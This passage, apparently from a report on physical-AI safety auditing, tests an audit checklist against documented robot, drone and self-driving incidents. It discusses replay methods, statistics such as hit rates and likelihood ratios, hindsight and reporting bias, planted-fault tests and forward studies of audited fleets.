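| MK30 crashes, 2024 | A false altitude could cut power in flight | Which sensors had to confirm a landing | Can one false reading trigger a dangerous action? | Hit |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | New prediction software upset an existing feature | Test results for the August release | Has the developer rechecked everything the change could affect? | Hit only if the auditor's scenarios included a school bus |
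| Tempe death, 2018 | Managers rarely checked whether operators watched the road | The cabin recordings | Does the on-site operator stay attentive? | Hit |
| Cruise collision, 2023 | The car could drive on after hitting someone | The rule for pulling over after a side impact | Does every stop end in a safe state? | Hit |
| Unitree G1 fall, 2026 | The robot kept moving its legs on the ground | How a G1 behaves after a fall | Does every stop end in a safe state? | Hit |

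Four clear hits out of five are no evidence that the checklist works, because these incidents helped shape its items. For example, the safe-state item lists "moves again with the dummy in reach" as a failure, which nearly describes what the Cruise car and the G1 did. A fair test needs held-out incidents that nobody used in writing the checklist.

### The crane in Tolleson

Two Amazon drones hit a crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025. The checklist item on out-of-date surveys easily catches this incident, but the result should not count as evidence that the checklist works, because the same incident was also used to illustrate the rule that a survey needs an age limit.

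The crane arrived at 5:30 am, almost an hour and a half before the morning scan, but workers didn't raise it until after the scan. A crew looking for tall obstacles could have seen a folded crane and correctly recorded nothing in the way. The drones' planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane's operator put the height of the raised crane at about 197 feet, according to NTSB Reports.

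It is unclear why neither drone avoided the crane. The operator estimated that they struck it at a height of 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone's data stopped at about 200 feet, when it was still about 150 feet from the crane. The drone may have descended in the last second or two, perhaps to avoid the crane, or the estimate may be wrong. The NTSB has published facts but no probable cause. Two judges should therefore record "too few facts" for the detection failure, particularly because Amazon had tested the drones with a crane in the flight path, and they might have passed if an auditor had repeated that test.

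Shepardson (2025) reported in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon had completed an internal review and planned to resume deliveries two days after the collisions. The review might settle the question, but outsiders would need to see it.

### The dancing robot in Cupertino

In early 2026 a humanoid robot entertaining diners at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struck a table and sent tableware flying. A video shows three employees trying to restrain it while fumbling with a remote control, according to The Daily Beast's *Restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos*.

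The explanations differ. An employee said that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance, according to a local newspaper report cited in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026). Haidilao said that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". It said that the movements were preprogrammed and that staff had brought the robot closer to the table than usual at a guest's request, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying*.

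Both accounts could be true, and neither involves a software fault. In both, the robot swung its arms where it had no room. An auditor following the monitor item that calls for placing a dummy close to the robot in every operating profile would probably have seen the arms hit the dummy.

The checklist does worse on the other conditions. It has no item for checking whether one mistaken press can start a dangerous movement, or for timing how long the staff on duty take to stop the machine. The emergency-stop test in the first section measures how far a robot travels after someone presses the button, so it doesn't cover a case where three people can't find the button.

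### Children kicked at robot shows

At least two humanoids in China have kicked a child during a performance. The better-documented case happened on 12 November 2025, when a five-year-old girl visited a science museum in Xiangyang with her kindergarten class. Her family said a robot that a staff member was controlling remotely suddenly moved forward and kicked her in the face. She lost four teeth. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a mistake with the controls, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*.

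*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国新闻周刊, adds that the operator was still in training, according to a museum official, and that the family had repeatedly asked for training records but received none. The article also quotes a second-hand account from a manager at an unrelated amusement park, who said the museum had no barrier, no cordon and nobody assigned to watch the spectators.

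Careful judges could disagree about whether the monitor item catches this case. It might, because a dummy standing where the girl stood would have been within range of a kick. But the museum relied on the operator to keep the robot away from people, so an auditor who found no monitor might accept the operator as the safeguard. The checklist clearly misses the operator's lack of training, because the items for human procedures test whether an operator pays attention, but none covers training records.

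The second kick happened on 1 June 2026 in Urumqi, Xinjiang, when a robot, probably a Unitree G1, hit a boy in the stomach during a martial-arts routine. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* reports that there were no clear barriers and that the exact cause was not established. The boy was not seriously hurt, and his mother complained that staff were slow to respond, according to The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026). An operator's error, a balance problem or a fixed routine with a child in the way could each have produced the same video, so a judge can assess the missing barriers but not the kick itself.

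### The chess robot in Moscow

At the Moscow Chess Open in July 2022, a robot arm broke a seven-year-old boy's finger. In the video, the arm removes a piece, the boy quickly puts one of his own on the same square, and the gripper closes on his finger. It took about 15 seconds to free him, according to The Washington Times (2022). The president of the Moscow Chess Federation said the machine had played many earlier matches without incident (BBC, *Chess robot breaks seven-year-old boy's finger during Moscow Open*).

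He also said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws and the boy should have given the robot time to respond. The federation had only rented the robot, so it had a reason to blame others. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *LLMs Add Safety Risks To Physical AI* treats the injury as a problem of lockout zones, areas where a robot must not move while a person is inside. The engineer's account differs slightly, in that he says the boy had not moved his hand away before the robot's turn.

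No technical investigation appears to be public, and the gripping force and the arm's sensors are unknown. These gaps matter less here than in Tolleson, because the arm closed on a hand under either explanation. An auditor who put a dummy hand on the board during the robot's move would have seen the gripper seize it. By ordering a stop at that moment, the auditor would also have seen whether the gripper let go. Both checks follow from existing monitor items, so it is fair to count them as hits.

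### What the held-out cases add

| Incident | Condition | Closest item | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cupertino | The robot could hit people or objects beside it | Monitor coverage | Hit |
| Cupertino | Staff could not stop it quickly | None | Miss |
| Cupertino | One mistaken press could start a vigorous dance | None | Miss, if the employee is right |
| Xiangyang | Nothing kept children out of the robot's reach | Monitor coverage | Disputed |
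| Xiangyang | The operator was still in training | None | Miss |
| Urumqi | Unknown cause of the kick | None | Too few facts |
| Moscow | The gripper could close on a hand | Monitor coverage | Hit |
| Moscow | The gripper could keep hold of a finger | Safe state | Hit |

Excluding the crane, there were three hits, three misses, one dispute and one condition with too few facts to judge. These verdicts come from a single reading, whereas a proper replay needs a second judge, and the sample is far too small for a percentage. The misses are more useful than the count because each suggests a new checklist item. All of these tests need a cleared area.

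| Question | Evidence to demand | Check | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person on duty stop the machine quickly? | Past stop drills, with the time each took | Give an unannounced signal during the most vigorous movement, and time the response until standstill | A time over the stated limit, or a person who needs help |
| Can one mistaken command start a dangerous movement? | A list of every command on the remote control and the space each needs | Send each command in the smallest space where the machine works, with foam blocks around it | The machine hits a block |
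| What keeps the public out of reach? | The measured reach of every movement, including a fall; the barrier plan | Place foam blocks where the nearest spectator may stand, then watch a public show | The machine touches a block, or a spectator gets past the barrier unnoticed |
| Is today's operator qualified? | Training records for everyone on the rota | Move a dummy towards the machine and see whether the operator keeps the stated distance | No record, or a dummy within reach |

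The Cupertino and Xiangyang incidents can't test the revised checklist because they were used to write these additions. Few robot accidents have good public records, so a checklist's writers can easily use them all and have none left for testing. The cleanest solution is to give a dated copy of the checklist to an outside party and test that version on every qualifying incident that occurs afterwards.

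### Hit rates and comparison machines

Suppose a larger replay catches 18 of 24 held-out incidents, a hit rate of 75%. With so few incidents, the true rate could be quite different. A common formula for the range, called the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of incidents and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives about 55% to 88%. Narrowing this to roughly five percentage points either way would take almost 300 incidents. The formula also assumes that the incidents are independent. Two drones hitting one crane should count once, and ten accidents with the same model of humanoid hold less information than ten accidents with different machines.

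Even a precise hit rate leaves out how the checklist treats machines that have no incidents. Suppose reviewers apply the same items to comparable machines without incidents, and 60% of them fail too. The value of a failed audit as a warning is then

0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25

This figure, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a failed audit multiplies the odds of an incident. If 2% of such machines have an incident in a year, the risk is about 2.5% for a machine that fails the audit and about 1.3% for one that passes. Few managers would take a machine out of service for a difference that small. If only 10% of the comparison machines had failed, the ratio would be 7.5, and the risk for a machine that fails would be about 13%.

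With 24 incidents and 30 comparison machines, 18 of which fail, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.86 to 1.81. That range includes 1, so the results would be compatible with a checklist that gives no warning.

The longer a checklist is, the more likely a machine is to fail at least one item by chance. If a well-run machine has a 5% chance of failing each item, and the items are independent, it has an 83% chance of failing at least one of 35. A reviewer who counts any failure as a hit could therefore seem to catch most past accidents with 35 questions chosen almost at random. So a hit has to tie one item to one condition, and the comparison machines have to be checked against the same item.

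However, a failure on a comparison machine can still point to a real hazard. Dozens of museums may run robot shows without barriers and never hurt anyone. An item that fails all of them is a poor predictor of which museum will have the next accident, but each museum should still put up a barrier. The likelihood ratio measures how well the checklist separates machines that will have incidents from those that won't. It doesn't measure whether a hazard is worth repairing, and it hardly matters to that decision when the repair is cheap.

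Comparison machines are hard to choose because they should do similar work for a similar number of hours, near a similar number of people. A robot that dances for crowds every day has more chances to kick someone than an identical robot in a laboratory.

### Hindsight and rival explanations

Hindsight bias is the tendency to consider an outcome more predictable once you know it happened. A judge who knows that a gripper broke a boy's finger will find it obvious that an auditor would have put a dummy hand on the board. Before the accident, the same auditor might have checked the power supply instead.

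One remedy is to hide the outcome from the judges. Someone else assembles a file on each machine, mixes incident and comparison machines together, and removes everything written after a cut-off date. The judges then mark every item without knowing which machines had accidents. This would be hard to do well with public records, because most of the documentation is written in response to an accident. When Surve and colleagues tried their questions on the Cruise crash, they could answer fewer than a third, and almost all the answers were failures. Judges would be able to tell from so many failures that the machine had been in an accident. Replay therefore works better inside a company that keeps equally full records for all its machines.

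Judges who can't avoid knowing the outcome can at least write down what else the checklist item would have flagged. If the item that catches the chess robot would also have stopped every robot arm in the building, catching the chess robot is only weak evidence that the item is useful.

The count can also change depending on which explanation of the cause a reviewer accepts. A reviewer who accepts Haidilao's account would look for a checklist item about space, while one who accepts the employee's account would look for an item about the controls. The MK30 crashes raised the same problem, because the press blamed rain but the NTSB found none in the area. Reviewers should judge such a case under each explanation. If 3 of the 18 hits hold under only one explanation, the checklist caught 15 to 18 of the 24 incidents, or 63% to 75%.

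### Which incidents reach a database

A replay can use only incidents that someone recorded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) names reporting bias as a key limitation of research on public incident reports and notes that the three most cited databases each define an incident differently.

Press attention affects which incidents enter the sample and how well they are documented. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping mall in July 2016, but only two about a robot that smashed a glass booth and injured a visitor at a Chinese technology fair that November. Filmed accidents involving children are easy to find, while a warehouse worker's crushed hand may be recorded only in the employer's files. Cars are probably over-represented too, because US rules require crashes of automated vehicles to be reported.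 Three of the five incidents in the first replay table involve cars. A checklist tuned to such a sample could become very good at preventing road accidents and the kinds of accident that attract publicity, but remain weak on factory arms.

A reviewer can partly correct for this by drawing incidents from each type of accident instead of taking the most prominent ones. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into 12 types. The most common type, with 18 events, is a robot falling onto a person. Injuries from handing over objects account for 12 events and contact with a swinging leg for 10, so a sample mostly of kicks would miss most types of accident.

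The Xiangyang case shows how late a serious injury can surface. Makers of humanoids said they knew of nobody seriously hurt or killed by one of the robots, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint. The girl had already lost her teeth by then, but the press did not report it until August 2026, nine months after it happened. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-written database entry, appeared at the end of that month. Sorting events by entry date would therefore put the injury in the wrong year. The entry also mentions a settlement, while City News Service had reported that the parties still disagreed. They may have settled in between, but a reviewer should check whether they did.

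A replay that counts database entries can undercount incidents. OECD's *Restaurant Service Robots Cause Disruption and Safety Concerns in Texas and California* (2026), for example, is a single entry that covers events in two states.

Incident records omit most near misses and many minor accidents. When an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, in November 2025, the NTSB classed it as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, according to FLYING. A replay based on NTSB reports would leave it out, although Amazon had reported the event and the aviation regulator was looking into it.

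Because near misses are missing from the data, a replay can make an effective item look useless. If companies fix a hazard whenever an auditor raises it, few accidents of that type will occur, and the item will match almost no incidents. Deleting items that never match could therefore remove some of the best ones.

### Earlier tests of AI risk lists

No published study appears to have tested a Physical AI checklist against past robot incidents. The closest precedent is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matched incidents from three public databases to the risks that companies had described in filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. For 1,901 incidents, the study had filings from both before and after the event.

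Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident in 852 cases, or 45%. In another 99 cases they disclosed it only afterwards, which would count as a miss in a replay. In half of the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk before or after the incident.

That share depends on how strictly the researchers matched risks to incidents. With 24 types of risk, the share missed was 50%. It fell to 42% with seven broad groups, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match. An audit checklist would also miss fewer accidents if its questions were vaguer, since "Is the robot safe?" matches every accident. Two coders checked 94 of the matches and found that in 89 of them the filing did describe the harm that occurred. However, almost half of these valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which would be little use to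 an auditor looking for a specific fault.

Allmendinger and colleagues used only filings that predated an incident to decide whether the company had already disclosed the risk. For 865 of the 1,901 incidents, the records didn't say when the harm began, so they used the date in the database instead. They report that the results hold with either type of date. Their sample contains only companies with at least one incident, so it can't show whether these companies were more or less likely to disclose a risk than companies without incidents.

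Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, checked 480 incidents against nine provisions from European law and an American framework for managing AI risk. In 77% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires. This is weak evidence that the companies failed to comply, because the study relied on public reports, which rarely describe a company's internal monitoring, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed.

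They also found that 88% of incidents detected by a company's own monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the Act's monitoring requirement, compared with 5% of the others. The gap is partly circular, because the researchers counted how an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. Anyone testing an audit checklist against past incidents could make the same mistake by letting a fact about the incident also decide whether the machine passed.

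Other work uses incidents to improve lists of risks. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compared the risks that AI developers had named with 869 recorded incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) recommends past incidents that may be relevant to a new product, which could help an auditor write checklist items. Incidents used to write the items are no longer held out for testing the checklist.

### Planting known faults

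A planted-fault test measures what auditors find, whereas replay depends on someone's opinion of what they would have found. Before an audit, a small team introduces faults into machines that are out of service, gives a list of them to an outside party, and later compares the list with the auditors' report. For the warehouse robot, the team might tilt the scanner by 5 degrees, mute a monitor, install an old map and remove the error column from a calibration record. Afterwards, the team has to confirm that it has reversed every change.

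The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real faults the auditors missed. Suppose the team plants 20 faults. The auditors find 15 of them, along with 30 faults that nobody planted. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the machines had about

30 × 20 / 15 = 40

real faults, and 10 are still there. Real faults are probably harder to find, because a team tends to plant things it already knows how to check, so the true number is likely to be higher.

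Testing a checklist on machines with planted faults avoids hindsight, because the auditors don't know what is wrong or whether anything is. To measure false alarms, the test should include some machines without planted faults, and engineers should check whether any faults the auditors report on those machines are real. The test can also directly compare a group of auditors who have the checklist with a group who don't.

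The main limit of planting faults is that a team can only plant faults it has thought of. Nobody at Amazon would have planted a crane that workers raised half an hour after the morning scan unless someone had already imagined it. Past incidents include unexpected conditions like this, so replaying them is a good way to find faults to plant. Some conditions are also hard to stage, such as a workforce that has been taking shortcuts for a year.

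### Following audited fleets

In the strongest test of whether a checklist predicts incidents, auditors score a number of fleets, an outside party keeps the scores sealed, and researchers count incidents over the following years. Nobody can fit the checklist items to incidents that haven't happened yet. The Ontario study of workplace audits compared scores with later injuries in this way and found that the scores generally didn't predict them.

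Serious incidents are rare, so such a study has to be large. Suppose 2% of the machines that fail an audit and 1% of those that pass have a serious incident within a year. Researchers would need about 2,300 machines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they counted near misses instead, and 20% and 10% of the machines had one, they would need about 200 in each group. These sample sizes are enough only if the machines are independent, so a study of ten large fleets, each running one shared model, may provide little more information than a study of ten machines.

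As with the Ontario scores, repairs after an audit could make a useful item look like a poor predictor. Researchers can record when each fault was repaired and compare incidents before and after. They can also randomly choose which sites to audit this year and which to audit next year, as long as nobody delays the repair of a known danger. Comparing incidents in the two groups during the first year would estimate how many the audits prevent, which matters more to the people near the machines than how well the scores predict incidents.

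A forward study may take three years, and the software will change many times before it ends. Developers can run a replay in a few weeks and a planted-fault test in a few days, so it makes sense to use those first to remove weak checklist items. The fleets in the forward study should keep the same version of the checklist, even if the machines change, because otherwise nobody will know which version the results apply to.
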